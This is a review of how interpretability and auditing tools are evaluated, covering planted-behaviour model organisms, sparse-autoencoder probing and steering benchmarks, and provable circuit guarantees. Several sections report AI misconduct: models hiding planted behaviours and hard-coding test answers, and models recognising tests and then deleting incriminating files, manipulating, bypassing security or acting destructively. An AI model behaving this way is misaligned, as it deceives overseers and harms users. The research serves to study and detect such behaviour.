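A single model organism could be unusually easy or hard to audit, so in 2026 researchers built larger collections. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 behaviours planted in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either chat transcripts that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models.

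An AI agent investigated each target model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another language model write many varied texts for the target to continue. This tool doesn't use the target's internals.

Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, the tools raised agents' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, agents with these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than agents with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but sometimes a lot. On one model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to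 8 out of 16 runs. Activation oracles raised them to 14, and two tools that don't use the model's internals raised them to 15.

Some failures were the agent's fault. One model had learned to write code that passes tests by hard-coding the answers, and its latents pointed to the input format of competitive programming problems. The agent had this clue but kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The scores therefore depend on the agent as well as the tool, and a more capable investigator might learn more from the same latents.

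Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested a narrower skill. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some got no training in explanation. A language model saw ten of a model's decisions, along with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest. These are the average accuracies:

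| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, but assuming a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

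Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to the decision. It was the most useful of the tools that read internals, but it only slightly outperformed the simple program in the last row, which averaged the predictions of many decision trees consistent with the ten examples, without using the models' internals. The program had an unfair advantage because the hidden rules were decision trees. Relevance patching was clearly better at identifying which facts a rule used, so it does seem to measure something about the computation.

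Zhong and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder scores were no better than chance at separating the facts that mattered to the model's decision from those that didn't. Several of the weaker tools mostly indicated which fact the model was reading rather than whether the decision depended on it.

Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that perform poorly on such simple rules are unlikely to work in a real audit. This argument is weaker for sparse autoencoders than for gradients. The autoencoders came from a public collection for the original Gemma models, so they had no chance to learn latents for rules that the researchers added later. A planted rule may for that reason be harder to find than something the model had learned before the autoencoder was trained.

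### How much the planting matters

A high score may also come from the way researchers planted the behaviour. Intensive training on one narrow topic can leave traces throughout a model's activations, even on unrelated text. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They made each quirk with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often.

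In the most realistic method, the researchers edited the data for one of the original training stages of OLMo2-1B, a model whose training data is public, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else. They also made "students" by training clean models on the output of quirky ones.

How easily a tool found a quirk varied greatly with the training method, even though the behaviour was matched. The realistic method often produced models that were harder to interpret, and the students were generally much harder still. Otherwise, no training method made interpretation consistently easier across quirks, tools and models. Szablewski and colleagues studied only models with about a billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller in bigger models. Even so, a tool's success on one model organism is weak evidence that it would find the same behaviour in a model that acquired it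 differently.

One response is to make better model organisms. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend checking that a model shows the planted behaviour, and also that it has kept its general abilities and its activations still look natural. They found that training on pairs of better and worse answers kept a model closer to the original than training on demonstrations did.

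*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones, and it offers a way to get known answers without planting anything. Researchers take something that an ordinary model already does, propose that a particular edit to the prompt would change it, and run the edited prompt many times to find out whether it does. A second language model, the predictor, judges the claim from the original transcript, with or without a tool that reads the first model's activations. Anthropic reported that no predictor with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did better than one that saw only the transcript.

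## Does the method beat simpler tools at a practical task?

People want to use interpretability tools for tasks with no planted answer, such as spotting harmful requests or changing how a model behaves. Simpler tools already do many of these tasks. A developer can change a model's behaviour by rewording the prompt or by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples. A researcher can detect a property by training a plain probe on the model's activations.

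Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that researchers had mostly judged sparse autoencoders by measures such as reconstruction error, which can improve without anyone understanding the network better. If an autoencoder's latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, they should make some difficult task easier than it is with existing tools. A classifier built from latents that is 95% accurate is no improvement if a plain probe is equally accurate.

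A fair comparison gives both methods the same labelled examples and the same amount of tuning. If a researcher tries fifty settings for the new method and one for the old, the new method will sometimes win by luck. The final test should use examples not used to train or tune either method, preferably including some that differ from the training data, because tools have to work in conditions their makers did not foresee. Complete equality is impossible because an autoencoder has already learned from a great deal of unlabelled text, and a chatbot's developers have already trained it to follow prompts.

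### Probing with sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain information that the activations lack. But they could make a property easier to learn. A probe on the activations has to find the right direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, whereas a probe on the latents might only have to pick the right latent. This should help most when labelled data are scarce or unreliable.

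Kantamneni and colleagues tested the idea on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with the model Gemma-2-9B. The questions included whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page and whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. For each dataset, they selected the latents (usually 16 or 128) whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations, trying ten settings for each. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing scores 0.5.

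They then imagined a practitioner who picks the classifier that does best on validation data and uses it on new data. They compared the results with and without latent-based probes among the options. Suppose a plain probe scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while a latent-based probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A practitioner with both options picks the latent-based probe and gets 0.87, so the extra option lowers the test score. If researchers chose by test score instead, an extra option could never lower the score, and luck alone would make it look helpful.

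With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Latents also brought no meaningful gain when there were as few as two training examples, when one class made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the examples, or when the researchers flipped some of the training labels.

On eight datasets with altered test examples, latent-based probes often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single latent scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

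Comparing against a weak baseline can hide such results. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for latents, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token, latent-based probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Using the highest value across the whole text raised this to 19.6%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also read the whole text, so more than half of the apparent gain came from reading more tokens.

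Latents did have one success, which was finding wrong labels in a well-known dataset of sentences that people had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. The output of a latent for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels, and a vote among three language models on a sample found that 25% of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression also exposed many of the mistakes, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

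Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders in March 2025. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on kinds of request absent from the training data. Plain linear probes worked almost perfectly. Probes on sparse autoencoder latents did worse, and training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

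Neither result shows that the latents are false. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give only a mild advantage over plain probing. With enough labelled examples, logistic regression will find a feature's direction without a dictionary, so even a perfect dictionary would only match it. A true account can also have no practical use because the task it explains is already easy, as with the trigonometric explanation of modular addition, which is among the best supported in the field.

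### Steering and concept detection

A latent could still be useful for changing what a model does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen or so methods at detecting a concept in a text and at making a model bring the concept into its answers. It used 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published labels for the autoencoders' own latents, which should have favoured the autoencoders. For each concept, the training set had 72 texts containing it, written by a language model, and 72 without it.

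For steering, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A method therefore can't score well by forcing the concept into gibberish. These are the averages over the four layers, where guessing would score 0.5 on detection:

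| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Plain probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
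| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Most of the autoencoders' deficit in detection came from relying on the published labels to choose latents. When the researchers used the labelled texts to choose a latent instead, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But word counts did about as well without any access to the model, so the detection test was fairly easy.

Better selection didn't improve steering. The gap between detection and steering was even larger for the plain probe, which had nearly the best detection score and one of the worst steering scores. Evidently, a direction that detects a concept doesn't always work for steering.

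Prompting also gained the most from a bigger model. Its steering score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the autoencoders stayed at about 0.16. If this pattern continues, the gap will be wider on today's more capable models.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' poor performance to the labels, many of which describe single words rather than broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up with labels from people, using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched a latent to a tag if the share of words on which the latent fired predicted the tag well. They dropped rare tags, along with latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

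On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting. The gap with prompting mostly closed when the judge considered only whether the answer contained the concept, so the deficit came mainly from less fluent or less relevant answers. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage". The method also worked at a layer they had not used for tuning. Randomly chosen latents with their published labels scored about as low as in AxBench, so the new setup had not made the test easier for every latent.

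AxBench started with a concept and tested whether each method could produce it, while in their reply, Jørgensen and Hansen searched for concepts that the autoencoder already handled well. This difference is bigger than any difference in how they set the steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all concepts, whereas they chose one for each latent, but Wu and colleagues report that they also chose the strength separately for each concept. The reply's results are good evidence that some latents control what their labels describe, but they don't show that someone who needs a particular concept will find a latent for it.

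The comparison with LoRA is also indirect, because Jørgensen and Hansen used AxBench's LoRA score and did not train LoRA on their own tags. Prompting did better on these simpler tags than on the AxBench concepts, so LoRA might have too.

### Comparing interpretability methods with one another

AxBench can't rank methods for finding circuits or the variables of an algorithm. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), evaluates methods on interpretability tasks, so a high score doesn't establish practical value. But it includes simple competitors, such as random circuits and individual neurons. It covers the Mary and John task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and facts about cities, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

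Mueller and colleagues fixed the replacement input for every prompt, because changing the replacement can change the task. They also kept some test data private. For the Mary and John task, the private sentences use names that don't appear in the public data, which guards against the failure on new names that Sutter and colleagues found.

One half of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. To avoid rewarding a lucky choice of circuit size, it measures faithfulness f(k) for circuits containing different shares k of the model's connections, from 0.1% to all of them. The distance between the circuits and the full model is

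distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

A perfect method would score close to 0. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75 and the gradient-based method EAP-IG scored 0.03. Patching every connection one at a time, which is far slower, scored 0.02. Methods that rank whole components instead of connections scored 0.27 or worse.

The benchmark also includes one network with a planted circuit, where a method's score is the chance that it ranks a true connection above a false one. The two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81, but patching connections one at a time scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues think patching may have scored poorly because it was too slow to run on as many examples, and because testing connections separately misses their joint effects. A single network is weak evidence, but this is another case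 where the circuit method with the best faithfulness score did badly when the true circuit was known.

The other half of the benchmark asks which units of a network carry a variable in a proposed algorithm. The measure is again interchange intervention accuracy. The researchers trained a mask to select the relevant neurons, principal components or latents, using the same supervision for each. These are some of the percentages, averaged over layers:

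| Units swapped | Answer to a science question (Gemma-2-2B) | A city's continent (Gemma-2-2B) | Carrying the one (Llama-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable | 88 | 75 | 54 |
| Neurons | 82 | 66 | 47 |
| Principal components | 78 | 63 | 37 |
| Autoencoder latents | 70 | 64 | 38 |
| The whole activation vector | 63 | 48 | 35 |

Latents did no better than neurons, which need no dictionary. This result is stronger evidence against the autoencoders than AxBench's steering scores, because bad labels can't explain it. The trained directions did best, as one would expect, since only they could be fitted to the variable. No method did well on carrying the one, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable or may represent it nonlinearly.

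*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which other teams tried to improve on these results. Averaging the scores of several circuit-finding methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples. The gains were uneven. A method that traces whole paths scored 0.02 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, where an older method had scored 0.01.

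In the other half of the competition, one team made substantial gains with nonlinear maps, and Arad and colleagues consider this progress. Nonlinear maps can also align an algorithm with a random network that can't do the task, so a higher score from such a map would be more convincing if the same map failed on a network with random weights.

### Misbehaviour that a test had missed

The best-known practical success involved a vector for awareness of being tested. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it gave the model 100 invented scenarios that offered a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence before an inspection. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in over 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence of how it behaves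 elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how researchers tried to suppress the model's awareness that it was being tested by subtracting vectors from its activations. Some vectors were autoencoder latents, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". Others were differences between the model's activations on two short descriptions, such as one of an AI undergoing a simulated test and one of an AI talking with a user.

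Every vector made the model mention testing less often. With some, it also began to misbehave, in at most 8 to 9% of scenarios. In one case, it deleted incriminating files it had previously refused to touch.

Any strong enough disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also subtracted ten randomly chosen latents, scaled to the same length as the test-awareness latents. This reduced talk of testing less than subtracting the test-awareness latents did, and it produced no misbehaviour. They also excluded garbled answers. The random latents are a fair control for the test-awareness latents, but less so for the vectors made from pairs of descriptions, including the one in the file-deletion example, because those vectors varied in length. A stricter control would use latents that are just as active in these scenarios but concern something else, such as company policy.

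The 8% figure is the highest result among many vectors, most of which gave between 0 and 5%. The researchers had also tuned the steering strength to produce large effects, so the figure doesn't measure the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Even if they had tested only one vector, a result of 8% on 100 scenarios would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 15%.

The effect also varied between tests. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in tests about financial crimes. Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also improved in ways that did not depend on recognising them.

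The researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model to check whether the latents matter without steering. Among responses that did not mention testing, the latents' activity predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This suggests that the latents play a small role in normal behaviour.

### When a useful vector has the wrong label

A vector can classify text well even when people misunderstand what it represents. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified texts about Italy almost perfectly, although its automatic label described the names of researchers. Another latent was fairly good at telling ChatGPT's writing from people's, with a score of 0.82, but it fired mostly on punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts tended to end with a full stop and people's with a space, so the classifier would probably fail on a dataset without that difference.

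A wrong label does more harm in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, because the conclusion depends on what the vector represents. If it represents only awareness of testing, subtracting it shows how the model might act when it believes the situation is real. But if it also represents ethical restraint, subtracting it would make the model less ethical, and the resulting misbehaviour would not show what the test had missed.

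Anthropic raised this possibility and could not rule it out, but thought it unlikely because the paired descriptions did not mention good or bad behaviour and the latents did not appear to concern ethics. The researchers also acknowledged that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. In the file-deletion example, the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which was unusual when it misbehaved in such scenarios.

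Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Steering made it act as it would in ordinary use. They built the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so the vector could not simply encode the planted behaviour. This supports the method, though the planted difference may be easier to remove than one that arises during a developer's normal training.

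Steering's success is little evidence that sparse autoencoders in particular are useful, since vectors made from two short descriptions also worked. Nor does it show whether steering works better than simpler remedies. The obvious alternative is to write more realistic scenarios, which Anthropic also recommends.

### Internal evidence in later system cards

Anthropic has since used internal evidence for a wider range of claims in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, investigators automatically flagged training transcripts in which the activity of chosen latents was above the 99th percentile. This turned up cases of manipulation and of bypassing security, which people could then confirm by reading the transcripts. A wrongly labeled latent does little harm here because it only wastes a reader's time.

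Claims about the model's state of mind are harder to confirm. One latent, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", was active when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. But it was active on words such as "dishonest", so it may have been responding to the vocabulary of wrongdoing rather than to anything like guilt. The investigators also found that positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Random vectors of the same strength would be a suitable control for this causal claim, as they were for Sonnet 4.5.

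The investigators used another tool whose output can include fabricated claims, and they treated a concept as well supported if it appeared consistently in that output at different positions in the text. This filters out random errors but not repeated ones, which could easily occur because neighbouring positions share most of their context.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions broke rules. Anthropic also reported significant rates of test awareness, which the model did not always put into words, and introduced more detailed measurements of it. A transcript alone may not show whether a model was careless or knowingly broke rules, and the difference matters for safety.

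At least one later judgement still relied more on behaviour. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Hua, who led the work on steering test-aware models, has criticised Anthropic for making confident claims about what Claude believes when no reliable science can establish what a model believes at a given moment. Hua asked whether the company had applied activation oracles or natural language autoencoders to a case in which Claude carried out an attack, and whether it had tried steering the model to believe that the situation was real. Hua also suggested inserting a sentence such as "Wait, this looks like the real world" into the model's reasoning to see whether the attack stops. This check needs no access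 to the activations, so it would also provide a simple baseline for judging the internal tools.

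## Can anything be proved about an explanation?

A proof can cover every input in a stated set, including inputs that no experiment has tried. Since 2024, several groups have proved theorems about particular networks and circuits. These theorems cover a network's accuracy or how closely a circuit matches the network. They do not show that people have interpreted the circuit correctly, and they are much narrower than a guarantee that a method finds the mechanisms a network actually uses.

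### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4, so on the input 5, 40, 12, 38 the head attends to 40 about 12 times as much as to 38.

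To turn this into a guarantee, the researchers wrote programs that take a model's weights and return a number. They proved that for every model M of this design

program(M) ≤ accuracy of M

Running the program on a model gives a guaranteed minimum for that model's accuracy on random inputs. A mistaken explanation can lower this minimum but can't make it false. Where the explanation leaves something out, the program assumes whichever possible value would reduce accuracy most, whereas an ablation experiment would use zero or an average.

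The most obvious program runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. It gives the model's exact accuracy and needs no explanation of how the model works, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

A shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head takes a weighted average. For the input 5, 40, 12, 38, the program checks simplified inputs, such as 5, 40, 5, 38, that keep 40 as the largest number and 38 as the last and use at most one other number from the original. Gross and colleagues proved that if the model answers 40 on all of these, it also answers 40 on the original. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³, or 262,144, instead of 64⁴. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as by treating all numbers well below the largest as equally harmful.

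| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without an averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick helps find the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) when there are too many combinations to try them all. Suppose y is 0 or 10, f equals y, and g equals −y. The sum is always 0, but minimising the two terms separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, because it uses y = 0 in the first term and y = 10 in the second. The trick moves the average of g over z into the first term, which gives the correct answer of 0 here.

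The last two proofs in the table required about the same amount of computation and scored about the same on the researchers' measure of how much the explanation leaves unexplained, yet one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other. The guaranteed accuracy therefore depends partly on the skill of whoever writes the proof. It also appears to depend on the explanation, since with the type of proof held fixed, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose attention more closely followed the simple pattern in the explanation.

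Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation. The guarantee measures the explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. Researchers have used compact proofs to compare the rival explanations of the networks that combine permutations. The evidence for an explanation is how much work it saves compared with brute force. High guaranteed accuracy alone is not evidence, because brute force gives the highest guarantee. Even a large saving doesn't rule out a different explanation that saves as much.

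### When small errors add up

Compact proofs have so far worked only on small networks, mainly because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. Their model computes its attention scores by multiplying several matrices, and the product is very close to a simple pattern. Approximating the product directly causes little error. Approximating each matrix separately takes less computation, but each approximation leaves a remainder. Nobody knows a short reason why the remainders don't reinforce one another, so the proof has to assume that they do. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

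Suppose there are 10,000 errors, each either +0.001 or −0.001. Their total has a magnitude of 10 if all the signs match, but typically only about 0.1 if the signs are independent. A proof that can't rule out matching signs has to allow for a total error a hundred times larger than the likely one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel in trained networks.

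*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes an attempt to generate proofs automatically, since people had written the earlier ones by hand for each model and task. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of latents. If ε is the largest possible error after a given layer, then

ε(this layer) ≤ K × ε(previous layer) + new error

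where K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 3 in each of four layers, an early error could grow 81-fold. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bounds were useless for the whole model but not within a single MLP layer.

Much of the new error comes from several features affecting the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions. In the model's middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty makes the computation easier to describe, but there is still no guarantee for the whole model.

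One response is to give up on the worst case. Gross and colleagues suggest using heuristic arguments, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed in 2022. A heuristic argument presumes that quantities are independent unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise, so its default estimate for a product is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Suppose a model fails only when two components both err, and each errs on 10% of inputs. A proof that uses only these rates must allow for failure on 10% of inputs, because the errors might always coincide. A heuristic argument that assumes the errors are independent gives an estimate of 1%, which researchers revise if they find that the errors are correlated.

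People reason about noise this way in practice, and the approach could scale much better than proof. But it is least reliable where an auditor most needs it, because a rare trigger that makes both components fail together is a correlation people may not have noticed. Christiano and colleagues left open whether any general procedure can accept good arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

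### Checking a circuit over a whole region

A second line of work borrows from engineers who use software called a verifier to prove that small changes to an image can't alter a classifier's answer. The verifier tracks the range of values that each part of a network can take. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, then max(0, 2x − 1) is between 0 and 0.2. When the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the input region into pieces and tries again.

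Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to find circuits in image networks. They joined the network N and a candidate circuit C side by side into one larger network with a shared input, then had the verifier check that

|C(z) − N(z)| ≤ δ

for every image z in a region. The region contains every image whose pixels all lie within a small distance of the corresponding pixels in one of three photographs of the same class. For classifiers, the condition concerns only the score of the correct class. The search starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still certify the match.

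For comparison, they ran the same search but checked only the three images themselves. This took less than half a second per circuit, but many of the circuits failed somewhere in the surrounding region:

| Network's task | Components | Certified circuit | Time to certify | Circuit checked on three images | Of these, valid across the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 15.8 | 10 minutes | 12.6 | 19.2% |
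| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 19.2 | 50 minutes | 16.5 | 46.5% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 29.6 | 17 minutes | 28.9 | 27.6% |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 6.8 | 3 minutes | 5.8 | 9.5% |

The comparison favors the verifier because the faster method used no altered images. A search that also tested a few hundred altered images would be a stronger baseline. The results also depend on the criterion. When digit circuits instead had to keep the winning class clearly ahead of the runner-up, 73% of the circuits checked on three images were valid across the region.

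The main criterion is also fairly loose. In the digit network, the circuit's score for the correct class could differ from the full network's by up to 2, and its other scores could differ by any amount, so a certified circuit might choose a different digit. Larger regions need larger circuits. Allowing each pixel to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01 raised the average digit circuit from about 16 neurons to 29 out of 34, making it barely simpler than the full network.

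Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against different replacement values. The verifier checks every combination of values that the components outside the circuit could take together on some image in the region, instead of setting them to zeros or averages. Circuits found with zeros passed this test 38 to 58% of the time, and those found with averages passed 33 to 63% of the time. The test removes the need to pick one replacement value, but researchers still have to pick the region, and the result doesn't cover images outside it.

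### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. Writing ⊕ for XOR, the nodes compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six values. Equal values cancel in pairs, so the network always outputs x₂, and a circuit works if it also always outputs x₂.

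| Meaning | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one node is essential | All six nodes: removing v₁ changes the output, but removing v₆ doesn't |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃: removing v₂ and v₃ together still leaves x₂ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside this one works | v₂, v₄: x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit anywhere has fewer nodes | v₁ |

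Hadad and colleagues use the first five nodes as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. But removing any one of those nodes changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal. The full network is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal.

Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be unique. This network has five: v₁ alone, and any pair made of one copy of x₁ and one copy of x₁ ⊕ x₂. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* points out more generally that verification certifies how a circuit behaves but doesn't supply a unique correct circuit.

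Deleting nodes one at a time can get stuck at a locally minimal circuit, where removing any single node breaks the circuit but removing several at once might not. Hadad and colleagues proved that if adding components never breaks a working circuit, a single pass reaches a subset-minimal circuit, from which no set of nodes can be removed. This guarantee doesn't cover the XOR network, where v₁ works alone but adding v₂ breaks it. They also proved that adding components never breaks a circuit when the verifier certifies circuits for both inputs and replacement values, provided that the replacement region includes the input region and that any mix of activations from different images could also come from a single image. A trained network can easily violate the second condition, for instance if two of its neurons always have the same value.

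If the property holds, researchers can also prove that no working circuit is smaller than a certain size. Suppose removing component a breaks the network, and so does removing b and c together. Every working circuit must then contain a and at least one of b and c, so it has at least two components. On 50 images of digits, some of the certified circuits were as small as this kind of bound allowed.

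### Does the circuit survive a change of examples?

A verifier checks a circuit after researchers have found it, but a slightly different set of examples might have produced a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, addressed this by running an existing discovery method 1,000 times on random parts of the dataset. Each run leaves out each example with probability p and votes on every component. A component is certified as part of the circuit if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold τ, and certified as outside it if the share is reliably below 1 − τ. The method makes no decision about the rest and leaves them out. The certified decisions are supposed to withstand any r additions, removals or substitutions in the dataset, where

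r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The image experiments used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6 by default, which gives 1.17. This rounds down to r = 1, so the guarantee covers changing a single photograph. Covering five changes with the same threshold would require leaving out about 89% of the examples in each run, which needs a large dataset. With enough examples, the researchers reached r values up to 59.

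The formula holds because changing one photograph doesn't affect the runs that leave it out, and each run leaves it out with probability 0.6. The change can therefore shift a component's share of the votes by at most 40 percentage points. A component with more than 95% of the votes keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority.

However, this argument does not support the paper's full theorem, which is that the component would be certified again on the changed dataset. Suppose a discovery method includes a neuron unless its input contains one particular photograph. The neuron gets every vote if the photograph is absent from the dataset, but only 60% if it is present, which is a majority but far below the threshold. The formula guarantees only that the majority decision stays the same, with 99.9% confidence.

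In GPT-2 small, certified circuits for the Mary and John task reached perfect accuracy with 13% of the model's connections, while the ordinary method needed 30%. In an image classifier, certified circuits raised accuracy on standard photographs from 83% to 95% with about half as many components. These gains are experimental results and not part of the theorem.

The image results also need careful interpretation, because the researchers tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class. A crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full classifier 7%. Because the circuits were usually right where the classifier was almost always wrong, they are also a poor explanation of what the classifier does on those photographs.

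Stability alone is weak evidence of correctness, because a discovery method that ignored the data and always returned the same circuit would be perfectly stable. The guarantee still helps with one worry, that a component is in the circuit only because of a single unusual example.

### Language models

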